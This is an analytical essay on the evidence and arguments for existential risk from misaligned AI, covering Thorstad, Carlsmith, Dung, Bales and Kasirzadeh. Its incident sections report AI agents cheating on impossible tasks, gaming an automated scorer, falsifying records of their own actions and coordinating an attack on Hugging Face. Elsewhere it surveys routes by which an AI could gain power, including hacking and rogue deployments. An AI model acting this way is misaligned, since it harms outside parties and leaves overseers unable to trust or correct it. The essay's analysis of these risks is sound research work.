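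This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but deception doesn't have to be selfish, and breeders can select only for what they can detect. Suppose that 40 out of every 100 training tasks are impossible and that each pass earns one point. An honest agent that passes all the other tasks earns 60 points. An agent that also cheats on the impossible tasks, and gets away with it half the time, earns 80. If developers deduct a point for each cheat they catch, the two agents tie. Training then favours honesty only if developers catch more than half of the cheating. If the deduction is three points, they need to catch more than a quarter. Developers could therefore breed dishonest agents by accident, even if none of the agents cared about its own survival.

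Boudry and Friederich do think that AI systems could be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry similarly distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which nobody does. They warn that evolving AI might become dangerous long before it matched human intelligence. Boudry discusses their paper in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). He agrees with their distinction but thinks ecosystem scenarios are further away than they suggest.

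### Knowing that something is wrong

Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o shows that the model could recognise an atrocity and explain why it was wrong. But someone can understand a value without being moved by it. A competent fraudster, for example, knows what honesty requires and uses that knowledge to seem honest.

What a model says it would do is also weak evidence of what it will do. Ethan Perez and colleagues found that some language models expressed a willingness to acquire resources, protect their goals and seek power. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, gives this finding little weight because the models may have been imitating text from their training data and might never act that way. The same caution applies to reassuring answers. GPT-4o was trained on many statements that one should not give people cancer, and nothing in the conversation rewarded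 disagreement.

The model's answer about the keys is less reassuring than Thorstad suggests. He jokes that it was "appropriately horrified", but the reason it gave was that the game awards points for opening chests, not for collecting keys. Taken at face value, that reason would lead an agent to leave the keys alone, but also to cheat wherever cheating earned more points.

Thorstad can reply that we would at least expect good answers from a model with good values. That is true, but a model with bad values and a good understanding of people might give the same answers. To tell the two apart, researchers have to look at what a model does when it has something to gain by behaving badly.

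### The evidence in 2023

Hadshar reviewed that evidence for AI Impacts, a research organisation. She read the literature, compiled a database of examples, and interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, but no sceptics.

Hadshar found the strongest evidence for specification gaming, in which systems exploit flaws in their goals. One collection had more than 70 examples, mostly from games and simulations, but some systems in real use had done harm. In 2019, researchers reported on a healthcare algorithm that used the cost of treating patients as a measure of how ill they were. Because less money was spent on Black patients, it rated them as healthier than equally ill white patients. This was not a step towards disempowering humanity, and Hadshar found no catastrophic examples.

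She found much weaker evidence that systems learn the wrong goals from accurate rewards. All the examples she found were demonstrations, some with crude differences between training and testing. Researchers could observe only behaviour, so they couldn't be sure that a system had learned a goal at all. And a system with a badly wrong goal often fails at its job, so developers are unlikely to release it. One program, for example, learned to treat rulers in photographs of tumours as a sign of cancer, which made it bad at diagnosis.

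Hadshar found almost no evidence of AI systems seeking power. There were a few demonstrations in simple simulations, but no convincing real example. She still thought power-seeking was a serious possibility because the theoretical arguments were strong, and she cited Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis and the theorems of Turner and of Krakovna and Kramar. But those theorems show much less about trained systems than her argument requires, so her review supports the forecast somewhat less than she thought.

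Two findings that Hadshar cites count against Thorstad's expectation that capability will make bad goals rarer. Perez and colleagues found that larger language models were more likely to flatter users and to express a desire for power. In another study, when the reward was flawed, more capable agents departed further from what their designers wanted, and the change was sometimes sudden. Hadshar concluded that the evidence was "concerning but inconclusive", and that nobody could be extremely confident that the existential risk was large or that there was none.

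### Cheating on hard tasks

By 2026 companies were using AI agents for long and difficult work, so there was much more behaviour to study. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps that clearly went against the user's intentions. METR scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. Twenty-five of the cases involve both.

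These numbers show that such behaviour happens, but not how often, since nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gives a better idea of the frequency. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, some of them egregious, to complete the task or appear to. Some apparently successful runs on long tasks involved cheating.

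METR also reports that, outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. Researchers have produced more alarming behaviour in tests designed to elicit it, for example by inventing a situation in which a model could benefit from harming someone. METR put little weight on these demonstrations. They can show that a model is capable of an action, but the model might treat the invented story as fiction or recognise that it is being tested, so the results may not predict its behaviour in ordinary use.

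The agents' routine dishonesty confirms the well-supported part of Hadshar's review and extends it from toy games to capable systems doing real work, but it doesn't fill the gap she found in the evidence for power-seeking.

### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any method other than the intended one. The benchmark's designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks could not be done that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

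Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. In Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The agents wanted to make it look as if they had properly completed impossible tasks.

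Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others cheat. A selfish agent would not do this, so the behaviour fits Boudry and Friederich's view that developers have not been breeding for selfishness. But it is not very reassuring, because the agents did not need selfish motives to cooperate in deceiving the scorer and attacking an outside company.

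The investigators also found that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined in anyway, because they thought the research into cheating would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. One agent quoted in the *Brief independent investigation* recognised the activity as malicious and declined. The others' behaviour shows that a model can recognise an action as wrong and still take it for the sake of a score. This is much better evidence of how models act than GPT-4o's answer to a hypothetical question.

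However, breaking into a company is a far smaller wrong than giving everyone cancer. Plenty of people would cheat in an exam, but hardly any would kill someone for a better mark. The breach shows that these agents gave too little weight to honesty and to other people's property, but not how much weight they gave to human life or to people staying in control.

The breach also bears on the dispute about instrumental convergence. The agents had the very limited goal of passing a test, yet they sought access, information and allies because these would help. Goal Pursuit predicts this, but the agents sought these things only as far as the test seemed to require.

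The investigators' account of the agents' motives is limited by its reliance on the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked. There was far too much of this for the three investigators to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. They worried that its summaries were too charitable and could not rule out that it had lied to them. OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might partly explain why they were so willing to help one another, but the investigation did not cover this.

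### Finding failures and correcting them

Sceptics can point out that people discovered all this. The investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts, which they believed captured a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the message board. The agents often planned their deception openly in their written reasoning, which they did not seem to try to disguise. They did try to falsify the records of their actions, but the only successful falsifications the investigators found were small tests. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were right that an agent is easier to investigate when it reasons in English.

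The investigation was still difficult. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, and the investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days. They were also working after the attack, whereas preventing one requires somebody to notice the plan among thousands of others while the agents are still running.

There is less evidence that developers can correct the underlying problem. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training as early as May, so the behaviour had gone on for about two months by the time of the attack. More varied training does not always help. In one experiment, an agent learned to run to the corner of a maze where the cheese usually was, and it kept doing so even when researchers sometimes put the cheese elsewhere during training.

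According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted to know whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would address its causes. The investigation at OpenAI covered neither question. Aviation became safer because investigators traced crashes to their causes and airlines changed their planes and procedures. The Hugging Face investigation is a step in that direction, but developers can't claim similar progress until someone shows that a remedy keeps working on more capable models.

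### From a breach to a catastrophe

One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last. Carlsmith's report predicted that smaller failures would come first and give people a chance to respond. The attack fits that prediction, but sceptics also expect capable software to fail in ways that people then repair, so the attack does little to decide between the two views.

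Defenders of the argument from misalignment no longer need toy examples to show that agents will knowingly do wrong in pursuit of a goal. Sceptics can answer that none of the agents is known to have wanted control over people, and that passing a test doesn't require such control. An agent with a larger goal might have more to gain from control, as rapid swamping requires, but that is an inference from the theory, and nobody observed it in this case.

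An attack on one company is nowhere near the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, let alone the loss of all human power. But the size of the harm doesn't show how far the agents would have been willing to go. A thief who empties a till containing £50 might also have taken £5,000. The limited harm is good evidence for the sceptics if the agents were reluctant to do more. If they were unable to do more, or the test gave them no reason to, the danger could grow as their abilities and tasks expand.

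The record gives the least support to the forecast's claim of permanence. Activity on the message board fell sharply after many of the agents' runs had ended and the attack had produced nothing useful for cheating. An agent that wanted lasting power would have needed to keep itself running. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could do this. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make these deployments highly robust against attempts to find and stop them.

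METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. Its assessment also depended on the cooperation of the companies, which could redact information or withdraw without saying so. Even so, a group of agents that is hard to shut down is very different from one that no government or company could ever remove from power. To infer the second from the first, a forecaster has to show that people would fail to respond effectively, which can't be established from the agents' behaviour alone.

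The investigators did not examine whether the agents at OpenAI would have done something much worse if it had helped them pass. Thorstad says nobody has given us reason to expect severe misalignment, and an answer would bear directly on that claim.

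## Whether AI could disempower humanity without an intelligence explosion

The most common reply to Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis is that AI could become dangerous without improving itself rapidly. Ordinary research might, over several decades, produce a system capable enough to overpower people. If that system had a goal that conflicted with human interests, how it had become so capable would make little difference.

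Thorstad accepts that an argument of this kind avoids his criticism of explosive growth, and he commends the attempt to make one. But he says it faces three hurdles that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument did not:

- *Time and rivals.* If AI improves slowly, other projects have longer to compete for power, and people have longer to learn about the technology and react to it. Bostrom acknowledges this himself.
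- *Ability.* If AI systems lack the "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom describes, somebody has to show that they could still cause an existential catastrophe.
- *Urgency.* If the danger is far off, there is less reason to act now. Safety methods for today's systems may be useless for their successors, just as methods for the logic-based expert systems of earlier decades might be useless for neural networks. Later generations may also know more, have more money and face fewer urgent problems such as extreme poverty.

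### Time to react

Carlsmith's argument depends on people failing to correct the problem in the time they have, but it doesn't require a single AI to surpass all its rivals.

He separates five ideas that discussions of AI risk often conflate: very fast progress, progress that breaks with past trends, progress that leaves one group far ahead, an intelligence explosion, and a single AI that repeatedly improves itself. He thinks each could be important but assumes none of them. Slower progress would give people more experience of small failures, but he has three reasons to doubt that this would be enough.

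First, developers may notice a problem without solving it. If they penalise an AI for lying, they may teach it to tell only the lies they can't detect. Second, more capable systems are better at predicting which attempts to gain power will fail. Failed attempts might become rarer because the systems had learned to wait, and people might mistake this for progress on safety. Third, some developers would carry on regardless. Carlsmith imagines scientists engineering chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and will design vaccines in return for food. During a pandemic, few governments would refuse their help, even if everyone knew that the chimpanzees might seize power given the chance.

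He compares the problem with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse. He admits that harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause, which would make a quick response more likely.

Thorstad is surely right that slow growth is safer than an explosion, but how much safer depends on the time between the first serious failures and the arrival of systems too capable to correct. Recent progress suggests that this time could be short even without an explosion. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and, as a precaution, made it the first model it treated as "High" in cyber capability under its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra became its first model at the "Critical" level about seven months later.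 These are OpenAI's own classifications of one kind of skill. Still, seven months is far less time than most legislation takes, though far longer than the hours or days in Bostrom's fastest scenario.

### The routes to power

Carlsmith lists eleven factors that could help an AI gain power. It might improve its own abilities, hide what it was doing, or break into computers. It might acquire enough computing power to run many copies of itself, which could coordinate better than human groups do. It might make money by stealing, investing or selling services, and get people to work for it by paying, persuading or threatening them. It might also take over automated factories and weapons, influence politics, develop new technology, or use weapons.

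He notes limits on many of these. An AI's success at hacking would depend on the defences of its time, large-scale manufacturing is hard to hide, and some research requires laboratories and slow physical experiments. He offers the list only as an illustration, and says that getting from seeking power to keeping it is "non-trivial".

Thorstad thinks a forecast of catastrophe needs a much more detailed argument than this. Citing Toby Ord, he points out that even someone who tried to kill everyone with all the world's nuclear weapons would probably fall far short of causing an existential catastrophe. An AI that caused a financial crash, manipulated voters or fired some missiles would do much less damage.

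The comparison with nuclear war is a strong objection to scenarios that rely on a single burst of destruction, but a weaker one to scenarios in which the attacker survives. Survivors of a nuclear war could start to rebuild, whereas an AI that stayed in control could prevent them from rebuilding. The AI also wouldn't have to kill most people, just as human conquerors usually don't.

But an AI seeking lasting control would still depend on people to supply and maintain its electricity and chips. If it wrecked the economy before machines could run one, it would lose that supply. To hold power permanently, it would need either a highly automated economy or many people willing or forced to work for it. Neither requires an intelligence explosion, but either would take time to arrange, and people would have many chances to notice.

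The best recent evidence on ability is about hacking. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute tested a version of it in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked, and completed the attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

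So AI systems are now much closer to having a dangerous ability that Carlsmith described, which makes one of his routes to disempowerment more credible than it was when Thorstad wrote. But nobody has shown how that ability would lead to permanent power. Success in a simulation does not show that an AI could defeat real defenders once they had noticed it, and the public version of Astra has the safeguards that the testers removed. Breaking into a system is also much easier than keeping control of it, and METR judged that older agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust.

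### Dung's argument for disempowerment by 2100

The philosopher Leonard Dung set out a fuller argument in 2024, partly to answer Thorstad's complaint that Carlsmith had left steps unexplained. Its five premises concern the period up to 2100:

1. People will be capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If they can build such AI, they will.
3. If they build it, some of it will be misaligned.
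4. If some of it is misaligned, some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
5. If it tries, it will succeed.

Dung uses "capable" to mean that an AI would succeed if it tried. This makes the fifth premise true by definition, unless an AI makes its attempt before 2100 and succeeds afterwards. Whether AI would win a conflict with humanity therefore depends on the first premise.

Dung supports that premise by observing that people came to dominate other mammals through superior cognitive abilities. An AI would have the further advantages of processing signals far faster than neurons do, never tiring, and being able to share information with its copies almost instantly. The computers that trained it could run hundreds of thousands or even millions of those copies. Dung thinks that larger versions of today's language models might be enough, and cites a projection that the computing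 power available for training will grow about ten-billion-fold between 2025 and 2100.

These are reasons to expect very capable AI. But when Dung turns to objections, he discusses only whether people could build sufficiently intelligent AI. He says it seems clear to him that such AI could disempower humanity, which is the claim Thorstad wanted someone to demonstrate. The comparison with other mammals doesn't settle it, because chimpanzees did not design human beings, could not test them in advance and had no human allies.

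Dung supports the second premise by pointing to the commercial and military value of advanced AI, and to the tendency of new algorithms and cheap hardware to spread. He thinks AI will be harder to restrain than nuclear weapons, whose spread countries have limited. Nuclear weapons require large, visible projects and add little to economic growth, while advanced AI is enormously profitable and may eventually be within reach of small groups. The danger of nuclear weapons is also obvious, whereas experts disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous at all.

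The same spread of technology supports the third premise, since avoiding misaligned AI would require every developer to succeed at alignment. Dung adds that developers usually correct misalignment by trial and error, which would be impossible once an AI had taken control.

But if many groups can build powerful AI, each system will face many others of similar ability, some of them working for people. An AI that could have defeated the world of 2024 might have no chance of defeating a world that contains so many comparable systems. Dung's reasons for the second and third premises therefore make the first harder to support, unless misaligned systems would cooperate with one another or attack is much easier than defence.

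The fourth premise depends on instrumental convergence. Dung argues that an AI will try to disempower humanity if it believes it can, expects to benefit, and would lose little by trying. He considers whether an AI might, like a person, have mixed motives that hold it back. He replies that we could not then predict its goals, and that only a small fraction of all logically possible goals involve human wellbeing. This reply again uses the number of possible goals as evidence of what training will produce.

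Dung invites readers to put their own probabilities on the premises. A reader who was certain of the fifth premise and gave each of the first four an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, would reach a 41% chance of disempowerment by this route. With 50% for each of the four, the result would be 6%. Dung identifies the premises people have to disagree about, but his argument doesn't establish which of these probabilities is right.

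### Disempowerment that falls short of catastrophe

AI systems could gain a great deal of power without people losing theirs. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and influential, but the cure also gives patients more control over their own lives. Bales uses this example in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* to distinguish the power *to* do things from power *over* others. Of the two, only power over others necessarily comes at somebody's expense, and only when it is illegitimate. Instrumental convergence is about the power to do things, so showing that people would end up with less power requires a further argument.

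Bales describes three forms that human disempowerment might take:

- *Domination.* AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- *Incapacitation.* People lose the ability to build a good life, for example by obtaining food and shelter or forming relationships.
- *Disenfranchisement.* Humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

Permanent, worldwide incapacitation would clearly be an existential catastrophe, but the other two might not be. If people kept most of the Earth's resources and a flourishing society while AI systems took the rest of the Milky Way, humanity would have no say in most of what civilisation did. Bales counts this as disenfranchisement. Whether it is a drastic loss of humanity's potential depends on how much of that potential lay in the rest of the galaxy. People who would be content with a good future on Earth may see no catastrophe, while many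 longtermists would see an enormous one. Disagreements like this may partly explain why the superforecasters were much less sure than Carlsmith that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

How bad the outcome was would depend largely on the AI's goals. A system whose goal is to advise on one share purchase in the next minute has no use for the world's resources, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means, might keep acquiring them indefinitely.

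The risk would also depend on whether force worked better than trade. Countries often get more from their neighbours by trading with them than by invading, because war is expensive and may fail. An AI that attacked people would risk being shut down, and people could use other AI systems to defend themselves. An AI with a modest advantage over people might do better to pay them, while one with an enormous advantage might have little to fear from them and little use for their labour. Bales therefore suggests that AI might seek power over people only in a "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to control them but still has something to gain by doing so. Even outside that zone, a system with unlimited ambitions might take resources that people needed to live.

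Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI is vastly more capable than people and insatiable in its pursuit of power, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky picture it, but notably weaker otherwise. He finds the arguments for those assumptions speculative and doubts that AI will take over. Giving up the intelligence explosion therefore weakens the argument more than Thorstad's hurdle about ability suggests, because an AI with only a modest advantage also has more reason to cooperate.

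### Losing control gradually

Trade protects people only while they have something to offer. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes a paper arguing that people could lose their influence even if AI improved step by step and no AI systems coordinated to seize power. Machines would become more competitive than people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. Although this process is called gradual, it might take only a few years.

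Economists' standard reason for expecting people to keep some kind of job is that, even if machines are better at everything, it can still be profitable to leave people the tasks at which their disadvantage is smallest. Those who fear gradual disempowerment answer that involving people may cost more than their work is worth. If a clerk produces £10 of value an hour but a company has to spend £12 an hour checking the clerk's work for mistakes, it won't hire the clerk at any wage. Investors might then stop paying for education, and AI-run businesses might eventually outbid people for land and energy.

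In the gradual scenario, people could lose control even if the alignment problem were solved for each system and every AI did what its owner wanted. Thorstad's objections to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit therefore don't apply. But people would begin with nearly all the property, votes and legal authority, and could tax AI businesses or reserve some decisions for themselves. Defenders of the gradual scenario need to explain why people wouldn't do this in time. Competition between countries is a plausible explanation, because a country that restricted AI might fall behind, but this is a prediction about politics with little direct evidence.

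Harm might also build up without anyone handing over control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and rival blocs have split the world economy. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, distrust prevents a coordinated response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

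Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread, but not that its effects would be permanent, and the world did not collapse during it. Interconnection could make recovery harder, because no region would be left unharmed to help the others, but this only suggests that recovery would be slower.

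Thorstad's nuclear comparison is therefore a serious problem for her scenario. If humanity could probably recover from the use of every nuclear weapon, it could presumably recover from blackouts, riots and smaller wars. The collapse would also disable many of the AI systems that helped cause it. Gradual disempowerment better explains why the loss might be permanent, because the machines would keep working and people might no longer have a way to take back control.

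His other two hurdles are easier for an accumulative argument to clear. Extra time doesn't help much if people are meanwhile losing the institutions they would need to respond. Kasirzadeh's scenario also starts from problems that already exist. Thorstad suggests that researchers might concentrate on better-evidenced issues such as bias, transparency and the effects of AI on jobs. If Kasirzadeh is right, work on some of these problems would also reduce existential risk.

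### How soon the danger might come

Forecasters disagree widely about when human-level AI will arrive. In July 2026, the Metaculus question list showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. Its expert panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that they would, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for a group of superforecasters. Together, the experts' two answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The standard for AGI was demanding, since the AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

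If the Metaculus dates are right, Thorstad's comparison with expert systems is much weaker, because AI built by 2032 would probably use methods descended from today's. If AGI is more than twenty years away, the comparison is more plausible, but it would still be hard to leave the problem to later generations, since many people now at university will still be working in 2050. Thorstad himself thought that the systems described in the power-seeking report would probably be possible by 2070.

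These dates are for AGI, and AI might become able to defeat humanity much later or never. Some forecasters may expect AGI soon because they expect AI to speed up its own development, and anyone who agrees with Thorstad about growth should discount their estimates. But some precautions make sense on any of these timelines. Kasirzadeh proposes that regulators in different sectors monitor harm from AI and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. The sector regulators could start with the AI systems already in use.

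## How much evidence a claim of catastrophe needs

Nobody can observe in advance whether AI systems would take power and keep it permanently, so people who read the same arguments can assign very different probabilities to that outcome. Those probabilities depend heavily on how likely they thought a catastrophe was before they read the arguments. Thorstad believes that this initial probability should be very low, and that people who forecast a catastrophe therefore have to supply very strong evidence.

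### Prior odds and evidence

"Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is a slogan, but Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives it a precise meaning. In terms of odds, the rule is:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 10,000 and the evidence is 100 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The new odds are 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%. If the prior odds had been 1 to 10, the same evidence would have raised them to 10 to 1, or about 91%.

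On this reading, a claim is extraordinary if its prior odds are very low, and evidence is extraordinary if its likelihood ratio is very high. Such evidence can be mundane. A lottery ticket's odds of winning might be 1 to 10 million, yet a line in a newspaper is enough to show that it has won. Even if the paper misprints one result in a thousand, a misprint would hardly ever show that particular ticket's number, so the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that the ticket has won.

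The likelihood ratio of a philosophical argument is harder to estimate. A convincing argument is good evidence only if people rarely come up with equally convincing arguments for false claims. Several arguments can also be weaker evidence together than they seem, because they may share an assumption. Two independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 100, would raise odds of 1 to 10,000 to even odds. But ten papers that all assume instrumental convergence are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

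Thorstad's blog post *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (Thorstad 2025) divides his objection to strong claims about the future into two parts. *Antecedent Implausibility* is the claim that such claims were not very plausible to begin with, and *Insufficient Evidence* is the claim that nobody has offered enough evidence for them since. He applies both to the view that AI poses a significant existential risk in the near term. Most of his work on AI supports the second part, but a low credence in that view requires the first as well.

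The table shows how much the likelihood ratio needed to reach Carlsmith's original figure of 5% varies with the prior.

| Prior odds | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 5 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 53 |
| 1 to 10,000 | 526 |
| 1 to 5 million | about 263,000 |

### What to compare AI with

One way to set a prior is to look at how often something has happened in a set of similar cases, called a reference class. AI is a new technology, and no new technology has ever ended human control. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if an event has not happened in n cases, the probability that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). If a thousand earlier technologies have not ended human control, the probability that AI will is about 0.1% by this rule.

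That figure is one-fiftieth of Carlsmith's 5%, but about 5,000 times the one in five million that Thorstad gave as his total when he reviewed the power-seeking report. Reaching Thorstad's total with Laplace's rule would take a record of five million technologies without a catastrophe. The rule is crude, but it shows that a clean record can prove little by itself.

The record is also a poor guide if the technologies in it lacked whatever would make AI dangerous. Looms and vaccines, for example, cannot make plans. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) object to treating AI as just another technology, partly because humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligent system. This is a good reason to think that mistakes would be serious, though it doesn't show that they are likely.

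Someone more worried might compare AI with the arrival of a more capable species, as Dung does when he cites human dominance over other mammals. The less capable side usually loses in such cases, but there are very few independent examples. Neither this comparison nor the one with new technologies seems clearly right. Most new technologies do not end human control, but they could not have ended it, and the species that took over were not built by anyone for a purpose, as AI is.

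Predictions of the end of the world are another reference class, and so far they have all been wrong. This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be around to record a correct prediction of extinction, but it is still a reason to be cautious about persuasive stories of doom. In the comments on *the ai messiah*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader accepts the arguments for AI risk "despite the low base rate", but thinks people who have often heard convincing arguments for false conclusions are right to be unmoved by another one. However, someone who took this to an extreme could never trust their own reasoning about anything new.

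Thorstad has a different reason for starting with a low probability. People could make countless strong claims about the long-term future, and most of these claims exclude one another, so most must have tiny probabilities. He would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, for example, to the "time of carols", a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever.

The reasoning is correct for a claim as specific as that one. But "humanity permanently loses control" covers many detailed futures, and so does "humanity keeps control". Each detailed future can be extremely improbable while the broad outcome is quite likely, just as any exact sequence of a hundred coin tosses is extremely improbable even though one of them has to occur. So a very low prior for the loss of control needs a reason related to AI.

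### Trends and speculation

Forecasters who have no good reference class can extend a measured trend or reason about things that have not happened yet. In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who reviewed his report, discussed how far forecasters can extend a trend. Kokotajlo had asked what developers could build with a trillion times more computing power. He based his answer on how language models had improved as they grew, which he called "drawing straight lines on graphs", and on the unplanned abilities that had appeared as they did.

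One worry about this method is that people in earlier decades could have used it to predict advanced AI too soon. Kokotajlo replied that before about 2010 they would have had no such graphs to extend. The computing power used for training was then growing by at most one or two orders of magnitude per decade, whereas he expected it to grow by five or six in the 2020s.

Carlsmith agreed that the trends would probably continue for a while. He thought it mattered more whether higher benchmark scores would lead to systems with the abilities described in his first premise. Carlsmith ended with a credence of 20% that such systems would exist by 2030, and Kokotajlo with 50%, even though they expected much the same trends.

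A forecast of catastrophe therefore cannot rely on trends alone. Researchers can plot the length of the tasks that AI completes, but they can't plot how much an AI would sacrifice for power or how well governments would resist it. Even a careful forecaster has to speculate about these questions, so Thorstad is right to ask for more support for claims about them than for a claim about next year's benchmark scores.

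Sceptics who extend trends can go wrong too, since two decades of slow progress may be no better a guide than a few years of fast progress. *The Slowdown Hypothesis* (Plebe and Perconti 2012) predicted that progress towards general intelligence would slow down because each success in AI reveals new problems to solve. As evidence, it said that no language model in twenty years had produced results comparable to those of a small network from 1990 with a vocabulary of a few words. The next decade's models made this evidence obsolete.

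### Multiplying premises

Some of Carlsmith's critics think his method made his estimate too low. They accuse him of the "multiple stage fallacy", Yudkowsky's name for dividing a claim into many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them together.

The survey for the superforecasters described two ways that multiplying the probabilities of premises can go wrong. Forecasters might forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they assess a later one. They might also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. If the right figure for each of six premises is 95%, the product is 74%. A forecaster who gives each premise 80%, because anything higher seems too confident, will get 26%.

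In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares 2021), Nate Soares calls the report clear and well-reasoned but its 5% estimate "much too low". As *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains, Carlsmith treats catastrophe as requiring all of six conditions to hold, whereas Soares thinks any one of several conditions could cause it. This difference greatly affects the total probability. If five independent routes to catastrophe each had a probability of 10%, the chance of at least one happening would be 41%.

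Kokotajlo multiplied his six credences, then said that his real estimate was somewhat more pessimistic because of the multiple stage fallacy. Another reviewer was surprised that his own six credences implied a risk of only 0.4%, since he would have guessed a couple of percent. He suspected that the number of steps had biased his estimate downwards, even if the argument needed all of them.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who put the product at 30%, had a different complaint. He thought the report should ask how humanity could reach a safe position, as well as how a catastrophe might happen, much as players of a strategy board game look for positions from which they can expect to win. Otherwise readers tend to picture one dangerous system and forget how many developers have to avoid building one. If each of twenty developers independently has a 95% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all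 of them do is 36%.

Carlsmith replied that asking how to reach a good future would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing AI that works as intended. He accepted that his report could say more about the need for a state in which nobody releases a system that disempowers humanity. Lifland's point is good, though the developers' chances of releasing such a system might not be independent. A safety method that worked for one developer could work for others, and Lifland suggested that safe AI systems might help to police dangerous ones.

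Multiplying the probabilities is still valid. A conjunction cannot be more probable than its least probable part, and people find long stories with plausible details easy to believe because they forget this. Anyone who gives each of six premises an 80% probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, must give all six together about 26%. They cannot reject that product, but if it seems too low as an estimate of the total risk, they can raise some of the six probabilities or add the probability of catastrophes that don't require every premise.

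The bias can also work in the other direction. Suppose the same cautious reader lists six things that must go right for humanity to stay safe, and gives each 80%. Multiplying these gives a 26% probability of safety, so the risk has risen to 74% without any new information. A forecaster can guard against this by making both lists, also estimating the total directly, and considering which numbers to change if the results disagree. The superforecasters' survey included part of this check, a question about whether the product differed from the number they would have given directly.

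### Whether one in five million can be defended

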